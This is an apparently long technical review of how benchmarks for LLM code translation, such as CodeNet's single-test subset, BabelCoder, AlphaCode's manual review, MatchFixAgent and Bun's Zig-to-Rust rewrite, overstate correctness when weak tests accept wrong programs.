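GPT-4 probably made much of its improvement without seeing the expected output. In the first round, it fixed 58% of the translations that had not compiled, 45% of those that had crashed and 48% of those that had given a wrong output. The prompt included the expected output only for translations that had given a wrong one. But if a program compiled after the first round and then gave a wrong output, the second prompt could include the test. Pan and colleagues do not say how much of the improvement came from CodeNet, or whether the repaired programs worked on other inputs.

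A passing repair on CodeNet is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than a first translation that passes. The first prompt contained only the source program and the request to translate it, so the model could not tailor its translation to the test.

### Later use of CodeNet

Other researchers kept using the subset after 2023, partly to compare their scores with earlier ones. *NL in the Middle* (2025), which tests whether it helps to describe a program in plain language before translating it, gives this as its reason for using the same 1,000 programs. It also uses Pan and colleagues' definition of success, which makes the scores easier to compare, but a wrong translation that passes the sample test will count as correct in both studies.

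*BabelCoder* (Rabbi, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reuses the subset with its single test, along with three other datasets. The BabelCoder system uses several LLM-based components to translate a program, test it and repair it. It avoids the problem with Pan and colleagues' repair prompts by generating its own test inputs and running the source program to get the expected outputs. The benchmark's test can then serve as a separate check, although it is still only one test.

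InterTrans, another system from 2025, translates a program through one or more intermediate languages. It searches many possible routes to the target language and tests the results. Fan and colleagues list CodeNet among the benchmarks used to evaluate it. If such a system can try many routes until one passes a problem's only test, a wrong translation has many chances to be counted as correct.

*CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) still uses CodeNet, testing eight models on it across twelve language pairs, as well as on AVATAR and a third dataset. Each model gets one attempt to correct its mistakes using feedback from the tests, and the same test framework then scores the corrected translations. This procedure carries the same risk as the 2023 repairs wherever a program has only one test and the feedback includes the expected output.

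Some studies have moved to other benchmarks, partly for more tests and partly for newer problems. CodeNet's programs date from 2020 or earlier, so a model may have been trained on them or on correct answers to the same problems in the target language. *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* introduces a benchmark of newer problems from the contest website Codeforces, with many tests per program, including edge cases. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) uses LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems published after May 2023, and cites the benchmark's carefully validated tests as one reason.

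The study had to leave out 16 of LiveCodeBench's 381 suitable problems because their tests were wrong, even though the tests had been validated. It dropped another 42 because they lacked an answer in at least one of the six languages, which left 323.

Fan and colleagues used three benchmarks with test suites for their experiments and did not use CodeNet. Their comparison includes InterTrans, so at least one system with published CodeNet results also has results on other tests.

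### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how many of the translations that pass this subset's single test are wrong. That would require running the passing translations on many more valid inputs, or having programmers read them.

The closest evidence is about programs that people wrote for contests. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 541,552 solutions to 939 problems, all of which had passed every test on the contest website. It reports that 43.4% of the problems had at least one accepted solution that was wrong. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, put the figure at 43.1% and identify the problems as AtCoder's, so they come from one of CodeNet's two sources. They also say that the 2023 study found the wrong solutions by generating extra tests at random.

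The 43.4% is a share of problems, not of solutions. The study found 3,440 bugs. If each was in a different solution, about 0.6% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The true share may be higher, because random tests can miss errors too.

These solutions had passed the website's full test suite, while a CodeNet translation has to pass only a sample. If the full suite includes the sample, the sample accepts every wrong program that the suite accepts, and some that the suite rejects. The 0.6% cannot be applied to translations, because people and LLMs make different mistakes and produce different numbers of wrong programs.

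CodeNet's own submissions could be used for a better estimate. The websites marked 29.5% of them, about 4.1 million programs, as giving a wrong answer. Running those programs on the sample inputs would show how many of them pass. The share that pass would probably be higher than for wrong translations, because many contestants test their programs on the sample and fix any failures before submitting.

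## The same translations scored with one test and with several

The study of BabelCoder (Rabbi et al., December 2025, later revised) comes closest to scoring the same translations twice. BabelCoder checks its translations on inputs it generates itself. The revised paper gives two scores for most language pairs, one from the benchmark's own tests and one from the generated tests. The score from the benchmark's tests is higher for all 20 CodeNet pairs, where each program has only one benchmark test.

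### How BabelCoder gets two scores

BabelCoder uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate programs, write test inputs and repair mistakes. It handles each program as follows:

1. GPT-4o translates the source program.
2. GPT-4o reads the source program and a sample test, and writes ten new inputs. The prompt asks for "complex", "difficult" or "corner case" inputs, chosen at random.
3. BabelCoder runs the source program on the ten inputs and records its outputs as the expected ones.
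4. It runs the translation on the same inputs, and stops if every output matches.
5. If an output differs, GPT-4o repairs the translation or writes a new one, which then has to pass a new batch of ten inputs. The process ends after a fixed number of attempts.

Rabbi and colleagues say the benchmark's tests are not used in translation or repair, but they do not explain where the sample test in step 2 comes from. A CodeNet program has only one test. If BabelCoder uses that test as the sample, GPT-4o has access to it when writing inputs, although the published repair prompt does not include it.

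### Higher on CodeNet, lower on AVATAR

The scores in this table are unweighted means over the language pairs in the study's results, and the values in the last column are calculated from the unrounded means. AVATAR has only Java and Python source programs, so the second row gives CodeNet's scores for AVATAR's eight language pairs.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Benchmark's tests | Generated tests | Difference |
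|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet, all 20 pairs | 1 | 96.0% | 91.4% | +4.7 |
| CodeNet, 8 pairs | 1 | 95.9% | 90.9% | +5.0 |
| AVATAR, same 8 pairs | About 20 | 89.9% | 93.0% | −3.1 |
| EvalPlus, Python to Java | About 16 | 91.5% | 93.3% | −1.8 |

On CodeNet, the pass rate is higher on the single test than on the generated tests, by between half a percentage point (Go to C++) and 10.5 points (Java to Go). For C to Go, 87.5% of translations pass the single test and 79.5% pass the generated tests. On AVATAR, the pass rate is higher on the generated tests for all eight language pairs, by between 1.3 and 6.3 points.

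Rabbi and colleagues write that scores on the benchmarks' tests are consistently better than scores on the generated tests, and conclude that GPT-4o can write more challenging tests. This is true of their results for CodeNet, where ten generated inputs are compared with the benchmark's one, but not for AVATAR or EvalPlus, where more translations failed the benchmark's tests than failed the generated ones.

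Which dataset looks easier also depends on the tests. On the eight shared pairs, CodeNet scores are six points higher than AVATAR scores with the benchmarks' tests, but two points lower with the generated ones. Differences between the tests may therefore explain part of the 20.5-point gap between GPT-4's CodeNet and AVATAR scores in 2023, though those scores come from a different model's translations.

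### Wrong translations or invalid inputs

Of the 4,000 CodeNet translations, 3,841 passed the single test and 3,654 passed the generated tests. If both scores are for the same translations, at least 187 (4.9%) of those that passed the single test failed on a generated input.

Suppose that all 187 are wrong, that the generated tests catch every wrong translation, and that neither kind of test rejects a correct one. Then 346 translations would be wrong and the single test would accept 187 of them, a wrong-program acceptance rate of 54%. The true score would be 91.4%, not 96.0%.

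But some of the 187 may be correct. The prompt for writing inputs contains the source program and the sample test but not the problem statement, so GPT-4o may write inputs that the statement doesn't allow. For the earlier squaring program, it might write 100,000 as a corner case even if the statement allows only numbers up to 1,000. The Java translation would then overflow, and BabelCoder would count the translation as wrong even though it is correct on every valid input.

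Oversized numbers are probably not the main cause. They should cause the most problems when the source language is Python, because Python integers have no size limit, but the average gap is only 3.3 points for Python sources, compared with 6.9 for C and 6.8 for Java. Invalid inputs can also cause a different problem in C. A C program that reads past the end of an array may print anything, and no translation could be expected to match it.

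The gap averages 7.8 points for translations into Go and between 3.4 and 4.4 points for the other four target languages. GPT-4o writes the inputs from the source program alone, so invalid inputs should be about equally common for every target and probably don't explain the difference. Programs that do not compile cannot explain it either, because they fail both kinds of test. Many of the extra failures in Go are therefore probably real mistakes, unless Go programs react to invalid inputs differently from programs in the other languages.

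More tests also give a correct translation more chances to fail for a trivial reason, such as printing a number with too few decimals. Rabbi and colleagues reduce this risk by rounding numbers to three decimal places before comparing them, but they do not report inspecting the translations whose two scores differ.

### Repair tuned to the generated tests

BabelCoder stops revising a translation once it passes a batch of generated inputs. This raises the generated-test score, because a wrong translation can pass by luck and is then not tested further. If three successive versions contain a mistake that changes the output on 10% of inputs, and each version is tested on its own batch of ten random inputs, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them passes.

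Rabbi and colleagues tried seven versions of the system on EvalPlus's 164 problems, starting with plain translation and adding or changing components. For each version, they counted the problems solved by that version or an earlier one. Between the second version and the sixth, the count rose from 139 to 153 on the generated tests but only from 140 to 148 on EvalPlus's own tests. At least 6 of the 14 new successes on the generated tests were therefore not new successes on EvalPlus's tests.

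Tuning of this kind raises the generated-test score, which can explain why that score is the higher of the two on AVATAR and EvalPlus. On CodeNet, the generated-test score is lower despite the tuning, and without it the gap would probably be wider than 4.7 points.

The AVATAR result also shows that the generated tests miss mistakes. Of roughly 1,900 translations, about 60 more passed the generated tests than passed the benchmark's tests. If the generated tests miss mistakes at the same rate on CodeNet, the true score there could be below 91.4%, even after allowing for some invalid inputs.

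### Whether both scores describe the same program

The EvalPlus breakdown raises a problem for the whole comparison. Its final figure, 91.46%, counts a problem as solved if any of the seven versions solved it, and Rabbi and colleagues note that this equals the score they report for the full system in their main results. Adding the earlier versions' successes raised the fifth version's score from 82.3% to 90.2%.

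Five runs of the full system on EvalPlus scored between 89.6% and 91.5%, so the main EvalPlus result would change little if it came from one run. There is no such check for CodeNet, but Rabbi and colleagues publish CodeNet scores after each of the system's four stages. Across 60 steps from one stage to the next, the score never falls. That would be surprising if each score described only the latest translation, because GPT-4o's output varies and a repair can break a program that used to pass.

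If the CodeNet scores are also cumulative, a problem could count as solved on both the benchmark's test and the generated tests even though a different version of the translation passed each. A wrong translation would also have had up to four chances to pass the single test. The figure of 187 would then be the difference between two counts of solved problems, not the minimum number of programs that passed one kind of test and failed the other.

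Adding tests also does not help if they all check the wrong thing. In the TransCoder test set, Rabbi and colleagues found that 33 of 464 functions return nothing, because they print their result or change a list in place. Comparing return values cannot show whether such a function is correct. Rabbi and colleagues added return statements to these functions, and suggest that the 81.3% reported for an older system, UniTrans, may be too high because its evaluation did not account for this problem.

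### Three language pairs where the older system leads

BabelCoder scores higher than Pan and colleagues' older GPT-4 translations on 17 of the 20 CodeNet language pairs. The GPT-4 translations score higher on the other three, all of which have Go as the target language.

| Pair | BabelCoder | Pan and colleagues | Lead in programs, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to Go | 87.5% | 93.0% | 11 |
| Java to Go | 87.5% | 91.5% | 8 |
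| C++ to Go | 94.0% | 94.5% | 1 |

Rabbi and colleagues believe the single test is responsible. They argue that it favours conservative or generic translations, which may pass more often even if they are less correct. This is possible, but they did not test it. They copied the older system's scores from published results and did not run its translations on any additional tests. InterTrans was the only competitor whose programs they scored again. On 31 problems with EvalPlus tests, it tied with their own system.

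The number of tests in a benchmark can affect a model's repairs if the repair prompt includes the test, but it can't affect the model's first translations. The older system's 93.0% for C to Go probably includes repairs, because Pan and colleagues report 72.5% for GPT-4's first translations. Some of those repairs may have made a program pass the test without making it correct.

Fitting to the test probably does not explain most of the 11-program lead. GPT-4 first failed to translate 55 C programs into Go, and Pan and colleagues' percentages imply that about 42 of these translations did not compile, 7 gave a wrong output and 5 crashed. Many of the mistakes were unused imports or variables, which Go does not allow. Only the 7 with a wrong output could have been fitted to the test in the first round of repair, which is too few to explain the whole lead, though the second round could add a few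 more.

Wrong translations can also pass a single test without any tuning, but this raises BabelCoder's score too. On C to Go, 175 of BabelCoder's translations passed the single test and 159 passed the generated tests. If the generated tests' results are all correct, 16 of the 175, or 9%, are wrong. The older system would have the same number of correct translations as BabelCoder if 27 of its 186 passes, or 15%, were wrong.

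The explanation also has to account for the pairs where BabelCoder leads, since they use single tests too. Something about Go may matter more, because after BabelCoder's first stage only 63% of Java-to-Go and 73% of C-to-Go translations passed the single test, the two lowest figures for CodeNet. On AVATAR, which has about 20 tests per problem, BabelCoder leads on both Go pairs, by 6.8 and 20.6 points. This fits the authors' view, but BabelCoder also leads on every other AVATAR pair. BabelCoder uses GPT-4o while the older system used GPT-4, so the comparison reflects a change of model as well as a change of method. A lead of one program in 200 could also easily disappear if BabelCoder were run again.

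### A Java function that sorts by accident

HumanEval-X is a benchmark of 164 programming problems in several languages, with an average of 6.5 tests per problem in Java. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) gives an example of a wrong program that passes the tests for its problem. The model CodeGen wrote the program from a description rather than translating it, but a translator could make the same mistake.

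The function should return the distinct numbers in a list, in increasing order. Apart from a line that does not affect the result, CodeGen's version does this:

```java
Set<Integer> set = new HashSet<>();
for (int x : l) set.add(x);
return new ArrayList<>(set);
```

The function doesn't sort the numbers, but for the list 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123 it returns 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, which is correct. A small Java `HashSet` has 16 slots. It puts a small non-negative number in the slot given by its remainder after division by 16, and lists its contents in slot order. The numbers 0 to 15 therefore always come out sorted, and 123 happens to go in slot 11, after 9.

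A test from EvalPlus, which adds many tests to these problems, uses the numbers −1 to −6. The function returns them in decreasing order and fails. It would also fail on the list 16, 1, because 16 goes in slot 0, ahead of 1. A Java translation of Python's `sorted(set(l))` that left out the sorting would have the same fault, and a test with only numbers from 0 to 9 would not detect it.

Rabbi, Ding and Yang measured how adding tests changed the scores of four small models. They converted EvalPlus tests to Java, C++ and JavaScript, which raised the Java average from 6.5 tests per problem to 748. The larger CodeGen model's Java score fell from 16% to 14%, or from 26 correct programs to about 23. Across all four models and three languages, the mean score fell from 11.7% to 9.7%, so about 17% of the programs that had passed failed the added tests.

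In a second task, the models received the first half of a correct solution and had to finish it. The mean score was 34.6% with the original tests and 32.5% with the added ones, so the added tests rejected 6% of the programs that had passed. The drop in percentage points was about the same as in the first task, but a smaller share of the passes was wrong, as in the earlier comparison of a strong and a weak model.

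More than the number of tests changed between these figures. Rabbi, Ding and Yang also changed some problem descriptions to cover corner cases and removed tests that did not suit the other languages. Some of the removed tests used very large integers, which are the inputs most likely to expose an overflow in a translation from Python.

Some of the added tests may also be unfair. One checks whether a C++ function returns the 90th Fibonacci number, which is about 2.9 quintillion. CodeGen's function times out, but it also returns an `int`, which is normally too small to hold that number. If the problem requires that return type, no program could give the right answer.

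### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could settle most of these questions by running existing translations on new tests. BabelCoder's outputs would be suitable, and Pan and colleagues have published more than 43,000 translations along with 1,365 pairs of faulty and repaired programs. The procedure could be:

1. Choose one final version of each translation and do not change it again.
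2. Write about 50 inputs for each problem from the limits in its statement, and use a program to check that every input is valid. None of the inputs may come from translation or repair.
3. Get the expected outputs from the source program, and compare them with the outputs of several other accepted solutions. Set aside any problem on which these disagree, because the source may have a bug or the problem may allow several answers.
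4. Score every translation on the original single test, on one new input chosen at random, and on 5, 10, 25 and 50 new inputs.
5. For each translation that passes the original test but fails a new one, have a programmer confirm the counterexample.

Comparing the original test with one random new input would show whether sample tests are unusually weak. The scores on larger sets would then show how much each additional input matters. Four more comparisons would separate the explanations for BabelCoder's results:

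| Possible explanation | Comparison | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The single test accepts wrong translations | The single test and the new valid inputs | The score falls on the new inputs |
| Many generated inputs are invalid | BabelCoder's inputs before and after removing invalid ones | The score rises after removal |
| Repair is tuned to the generated tests | The batches used in repair and a new batch from the same prompt | The score falls on the new batch |
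| AVATAR's problems are harder, and its number of tests matters little | One random AVATAR test and all 20 | The score barely changes |

The AVATAR comparison needs no new tests, because a researcher only has to run the existing ones and record each result separately.

The experiment should also include translations that fail the original test, since some of them may be correct. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* shows how to check this. Rabbi and colleagues took 150 failed GPT-4o translations, left the code unchanged, and examined the compiler's messages, the program's output and the test settings. Each of the three annotators read a different set of programs, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. A new study could measure agreement by having two people read each program.

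Running BabelCoder's 3,841 passing CodeNet translations on 50 inputs each would take about 192,000 runs, or a little over two days on one processor at one second per run. If 5% of the passes were wrong and the translations were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider because the 4,000 translations come from 1,000 source programs, and a program that is hard to translate into Java may be hard to translate into Go too.

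## Manual review of programs that passed their tests

A programmer who reads a program can notice mistakes that its tests don't trigger, so reading programs that passed is the most direct way to estimate what share of them are wrong. Because this is slow, researchers have read only small samples.

### Fifty passing programs from each dataset

The best-known review, from 2022, examined programs from AlphaCode, a system that Li and colleagues built to solve contest problems. AlphaCode writes each program from a problem description rather than translating a source program. The review covered three datasets: APPS, a 2021 collection of programming problems; HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises; and CodeContests, which Li and colleagues assembled. For each dataset, an AlphaCode model with 1 billion parameters wrote many programs per problem. Li and colleagues then randomly chose 50 of the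 problems it had solved and read one passing program for each.

They reviewed two versions of CodeContests. The "raw" version has only the tests collected from existing sources, while the final version adds more tests and leaves out problems whose tests were too weak. The counts and ranges in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs written per problem | Wrong, out of 50 | 95% range for the share | Correct but too slow |
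|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 30 (60%) | 46–72% | 5 |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 15 (30%) | 19–44% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 31 (62%) | 48–74% | 13 |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 2 (4%) | 1–13% | 21 |

The 4% comes from only two programs in a sample of 50, so the true share could easily be three times as high. The two-point difference between APPS and raw CodeContests could be chance, but the fall from 62% to 4% is far too large to be. The ranges account only for chance in which programs were sampled. If a reviewer overlooked a subtle mistake, the true share would be higher.

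APPS has almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet twice the share of wrong passes. Harder problems and more attempts probably explain part of this. Li and colleagues also point out that some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high, and that several tests may check much the same thing.

### New tests from old ones

Li and colleagues made the extra tests by mutation, which means making small random changes to existing inputs:

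1. They took an existing test input and changed it, for example by raising or lowering a whole number, swapping or replacing characters in a string, or flipping bits in a binary number.
2. They ran 30 correct solutions to the problem on the new input.
3. They kept the input only if all 30 solutions gave the same output, which became the expected output.
4. They stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time.

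This produced the full 200 tests for all but 6.3% of the problems, where the input format was too complicated.

The check against 30 solutions supplies an expected output without anyone working it out by hand. It also removes many inputs that have several right answers, because the solutions will probably give different ones. But if one of the 30 is wrong on an unusual input, the solutions disagree and the check discards the input, even though it exposed a real mistake. This could happen fairly often, since *Who Judges the Judge* found wrong accepted solutions for 43.4% of its problems.

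Matching outputs do not prove that an input is valid either. A mutation can raise a number above the limit in the problem statement, and 30 Python solutions would probably still give the same answer. A correct Java translation could then overflow and fail. Oversized inputs could cause the same problem for BabelCoder.

Li and colleagues then filtered the parts of CodeContests that they use for evaluation, keeping only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different outputs among those tests. Hidden tests are those that Codeforces does not print in the problem description. Requiring two outputs stops a program from passing by always printing the same word, such as "YES". Every problem in the CodeNet subset would fail this filter because each has only one test.

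The new tests and the filter were introduced at the same time, so the review cannot show how much each contributed to the fall from 62% to 4%.

Neither change did much about slow programs, which made up 21 of the 50 in the final version. Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the collected tests include few large inputs, and changing a short input usually gives another short input. Slow programs are probably less of a problem in translation, because a translation normally keeps its source program's algorithm. However, the shortage of large inputs could also hide an overflow.

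### Why these figures do not carry over to translation

The review does not show that 60% of the translations that pass a benchmark are wrong, partly because AlphaCode makes many more attempts at each problem. Most translation benchmarks score one translation per problem, or the last of a few repairs. Suppose AlphaCode cannot solve a certain problem, but one in 100,000 of its wrong programs passes the tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 0.2% if it writes 200 programs, about 10% with 10,000, and almost 100% with a million. If one does pass, the problem counts as solved, and every passing program that a reviewer could read is wrong.

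The review also samples one program per solved problem, so an easy problem with 100,000 correct programs counts as much as a hard problem with a single program that passed by luck. A random sample of all passing programs would probably have contained a lower share of wrong ones.

A third reason is that most of AlphaCode's programs were wrong, whereas a good translator gets most of its programs right. Even if the tests accepted the same fraction of wrong programs from both, a much smaller share of the translator's passing programs would be wrong, as with the strong and weak models earlier.

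One difference works in the opposite direction, because tests probably accept a larger fraction of wrong translations than of AlphaCode's wrong programs. The sample tests in the problem descriptions rejected about 99% of AlphaCode's programs, so they accepted at most about 1% of the wrong ones. CodeNet's single tests are also samples from problem descriptions, but BabelCoder's results gave a rough estimate that they accept 54% of wrong translations. Most of AlphaCode's failures did not come close to solving the problem, whereas a wrong translation usually follows a working program line by line and differs from it in one or two places. BabelCoder had also already repaired many of the obvious mistakes.

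The review shows that a dozen contest tests per problem can be far too few when a system has many chances to pass them, but evidence about translations has to come from reading the translated programs themselves.

### Reviewing cases where two tools disagree

*MatchFixAgent* (September 2025) presents a tool of the same name that checks whether translated functions from real software projects are equivalent to their sources. The paper compares the tool's results with those of earlier validators, which rely mainly on the projects' existing unit tests.

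The new tool uses an LLM, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the main experiments. It first compares six aspects of the two functions, including how they branch, which library functions they call and how they handle errors. An LLM agent then writes and runs tests based on those comparisons, and another agent gives the final verdict. Each verdict took about five minutes and cost $1.22 on average.

The study covers 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects. The pairs come from three translation systems and one benchmark. Oxidizer translates Go to Rust, and Skel translates Python to JavaScript. *ALPHATRANS* (Ibrahimzada, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes the third system, which translates Java to Python. The benchmark, RustRepoTrans, is based on projects that programmers translated into Rust by hand.

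The new tool and an earlier validator both produced verdicts for 1,571 pairs. The verdicts matched for 72.8% of them, leaving 428 disagreements. Two of the study's authors reviewed a sample of up to five disagreements in each direction from every project. They excluded 14 cases for technical reasons, leaving 145. The counts in each row below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Origin of the pairs | Pairs with two verdicts | Agreement | Disagreements reviewed | Decided for the new tool |
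|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | 190 | 63.7% | 44 | 37 (84.1%) |
| AlphaTrans | 758 | 69.3% | 34 | 25 (73.5%) |
| Skel | 294 | 79.3% | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| RustRepoTrans | 329 | 80.2% | 24 | 3 (12.5%) |
| All | 1,571 | 72.8% | 145 | 88 (60.7%) |

The earlier validator was wrong in the 88 cases that the new tool won. The reviewers traced 42 of these errors, slightly less than half, to inadequate unit tests. In those cases the translation was wrong, but no test had an input that showed it. Another 27 errors came from faults in passing values between the two languages, 11 from too strict a definition of equivalence, and 8 from other causes.

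The earlier validators accepted 1,140 translations. The 42 cases mean that at least 3.7% of those were wrong but passed because the tests were weak. The reviewers read only about a third of the disagreements. If the rest were similar, about 124 of the accepted translations, or 11%, would be wrong. This estimate is crude because the sample took at most ten cases from any project, however many disagreements it had.

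### Where the older tests did better

Manual review found the new tool wrong in 21 of the 24 disagreements on RustRepoTrans. In seven, the LLM described a difference that did not exist. In six, its own tests missed a real difference, and in another six it was too strict. One of the overly strict verdicts concerned a C function that checks that a pointer is not null and then returns a copy of a string. The Rust version has no such check and returns a read-only reference to the string. Rust's type system ensures that the value is never null and that the caller cannot change the string, so a programmer would not care about either difference.

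*MatchFixAgent* attributes the poor result partly to the size and complexity of these projects. It excludes a further 11 disagreements on RustRepoTrans because the correct Rust version deliberately behaves differently from the source. Unit tests were right in most of the disputed cases here, so an LLM's verdict that a tested translation is wrong is not reliable evidence of an error.

On the other three sets, manual review found the new tool wrong in 36 disagreements. In seven of them, the tool used an input that could never occur in normal use. For example, it set the internal data of a text-ranking library to a state that the library's public functions never produce. Different outputs on such an invalid input are not a counterexample.

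### What a review of disagreements leaves out

Nobody reviewed the translations on which the two tools agreed, including at least 862 that both marked as equivalent. If neither tool tried an input that would expose a mistake, that mistake is missing from every figure above.

The reviewers also checked only the "not equivalent" verdicts. When such a verdict was mistaken, they sided with the tool that had said "equivalent", without establishing that the functions were equivalent. *MatchFixAgent* acknowledges that the review therefore doesn't measure the tool's true accuracy. The 60.7% is the share of sampled disagreements in which the reviewers sided with MatchFixAgent, and a tool could be favored in most disagreements while making many mistakes that the other tool also makes.

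Judging equivalence was not easy even for people. The two reviewers, who were evaluating their own tool, initially disagreed on 27 of the 145 cases (18.6%) and settled them by discussion.

### Characters and bytes

One of the wrong translations that passed is a Go program from the Oxidizer set. It counts the characters in a string. The Rust translation uses `.len()`, which counts bytes. In simplified form, the difference comes down to one line of Go:

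```go
n := len([]rune(s))
```

and one line of Rust:

```rust
let n = s.len();
```

Both languages normally store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each ASCII character and two to four bytes for any other character. ASCII includes unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation.

| Input | Go counts | Rust counts |
|---|---|---|
| `cafe` | 4 | 4 |
| `café` | 4 | 5 |
| `日本` | 2 | 6 |
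| `😊` | 1 | 4 |

Oxidizer accepted the translation because the project's tests contained only ASCII text. More ASCII tests would not have exposed the error, because byte and character counts are always equal for ASCII. The new tool tested a four-byte emoji, which produced different outputs, and replaced `.len()` with `.chars().count()`.

This case resembles the remainder program that was tested only on positive numbers. A programmer who knows both languages would probably think to try an accented letter, but the people who wrote the Go tests had no reason to. They were testing for mistakes in the Go program, where nobody doubted the character count. Tests inherited from the source program often have this weakness because they are written to catch the mistakes people make in the source language.

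### Tests that never run the code

A test can detect a mistake only in code it runs. Method coverage is the share of a project's methods (functions that belong to a class) that run at least once during testing. Ibrahimzada and colleagues measured it for the ten Java projects they translated to Python, five of which are shown here.

| Project | Tests | Methods | Method coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
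| Commons CLI | 437 | 273 | 94.1% |
| Commons Exec | 70 | 248 | 54.8% |
| Jansi | 107 | 409 | 23.5% |
| Commons Pool | 73 | 682 | 22.3% |
| Commons FileUpload | 39 | 192 | 13.0% |
| All ten projects | 2,719 | 4,654 | 56.6% |

The 39 tests for FileUpload run only 25 of its 192 methods. A translation could get the other 167 wrong and still pass every test. Across the ten projects, 2,719 tests fail to run about 2,020 methods. The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage. Jansi has more tests than Exec, but the share of its methods that they run is less than half of Exec's.

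Ibrahimzada and colleagues do not count an unexecuted method as correct, so low coverage does not inflate their results. They report that 25.1% of the methods are functionally equivalent, as far as the existing tests can show. Low coverage could inflate results much more in a benchmark that gives a whole project one pass or fail. They also asked two developers to repair four of the translated projects until all the tests passed. This took 5.5 hours for FileUpload and 34 hours for the largest of the four. FileUpload is the smallest project, but the work may also have been quicker because the tests check so little of its code.

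The untested methods are probably simpler than the tested ones. Ibrahimzada and colleagues found that many of them only read or set a stored value, or have no code of their own. Such methods are hard to mistranslate, so mistakes are likely to be less common among the untested methods.

A wrong program can also pass tests that have high coverage. The tests ran the program that counted bytes, but never on an input that exposed the error. The original tests in these projects run 27 methods each on average, and a test that checks only the final result may miss a wrong value along the way. When Ibrahimzada and colleagues used the program EvoSuite to generate more tests, coverage of FileUpload rose to 70.3%. But some of those tests don't check the result, and some of the checks may be trivial.

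Published coverage figures can also be inconsistent. *MatchFixAgent* lists test coverage of 100% for FileUpload, but later reports that its generated tests raised coverage by 78.1 points to 98.9%, so the original tests must have covered about 21%.

### A large translation in use

Contest programs and single functions are small, but LLMs have also been used to translate large programs. In May 2026 the developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript and TypeScript, replaced its 535,496 lines of Zig with a Rust translation written by the LLM Claude. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how they did it and what went wrong. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

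Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript. The tests run Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. Before the developers adopted the translation, it passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

At least two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code that another copy wrote. The reviewers received only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One of the mistakes they caught, in code that compiled and looked plausible, would have freed a block of memory that another library was still using. Sumner also read much of the code, comparing it with the Zig original.

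By July 8 the developers knew of 19 cases in which the translation had broken something that used to work, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as `%` does in Python and Java, and Sumner describes four of them.

The first involves a check that a value is what the programmer expects. In simplified form, the Zig code was:

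```zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
```

and the Rust code was:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The function returns a value and also adds a file to a list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. In Zig, the call always runs. Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from release builds, the versions meant for users, so in those builds the file was never added and some pages stopped updating correctly. The debug builds that developers use for testing still ran the call, so no input could have exposed the mistake there.

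The second difference appears when Bun reads text in UTF-16, a format that uses two bytes for most characters. If the data has an odd number of bytes, one is left over. The Zig version ignored the extra byte, while the Rust version crashed.

The third began with a temporary value that nobody replaced, so the translation set the size of a block of storage to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also made it possible to trigger a mistake copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of a list without detecting the error. Rust checks for this and stopped the program.

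The fourth was cosmetic. Bun marks coloured text with codes such as `<r>`. The Zig version processed these codes before inserting a package name, but the Rust version processed them afterwards, so it displayed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

The UTF-16 crash and the filename limit each appeared only with an unusual input, and a test with the right input would have caught either. The first mistake also required running the right build. A suite with over a million checks had missed all of them, but its failures had also led Claude to fix many others. When the developers first ran the full suite on their test servers, 972 test files failed.

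The suite also produced at least one failure that was not a mistake in the translation. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack memory. The Rust version uses less stack memory and read the file successfully. This differs from the source program's behaviour, but few users would want the error back.

The count of 19 is probably too low. When Sumner published it, the Rust version was available only as a preview and inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had used it since June 17. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code included the Rust version by searching an installed copy, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files. Claude Code is widely used, but it is only one application and may use only some of Bun's features. The first stable release written in Rust came out on August 20 (Bun,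 2026).

After adopting the translation, the developers began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Fuzzing means running a program continuously on automatically generated inputs. By July the parsers had run 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes, though some of the bugs they addressed may have been in the Zig version too.

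## Experiments with generated tests

Tests are easier to generate for translation than for most programming tasks because the source program can supply the expected outputs. The tester only needs valid inputs, and a computer can generate thousands of them.

UniTrans, the translation system in *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), generates tests from the source program. An LLM proposes inputs, UniTrans runs the source program on them, and each input that runs successfully becomes a test case with the source program's output as the expected output. BabelCoder generates tests in much the same way, and both systems can produce inputs that run successfully but are invalid.

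### EvalPlus and the fall in scores

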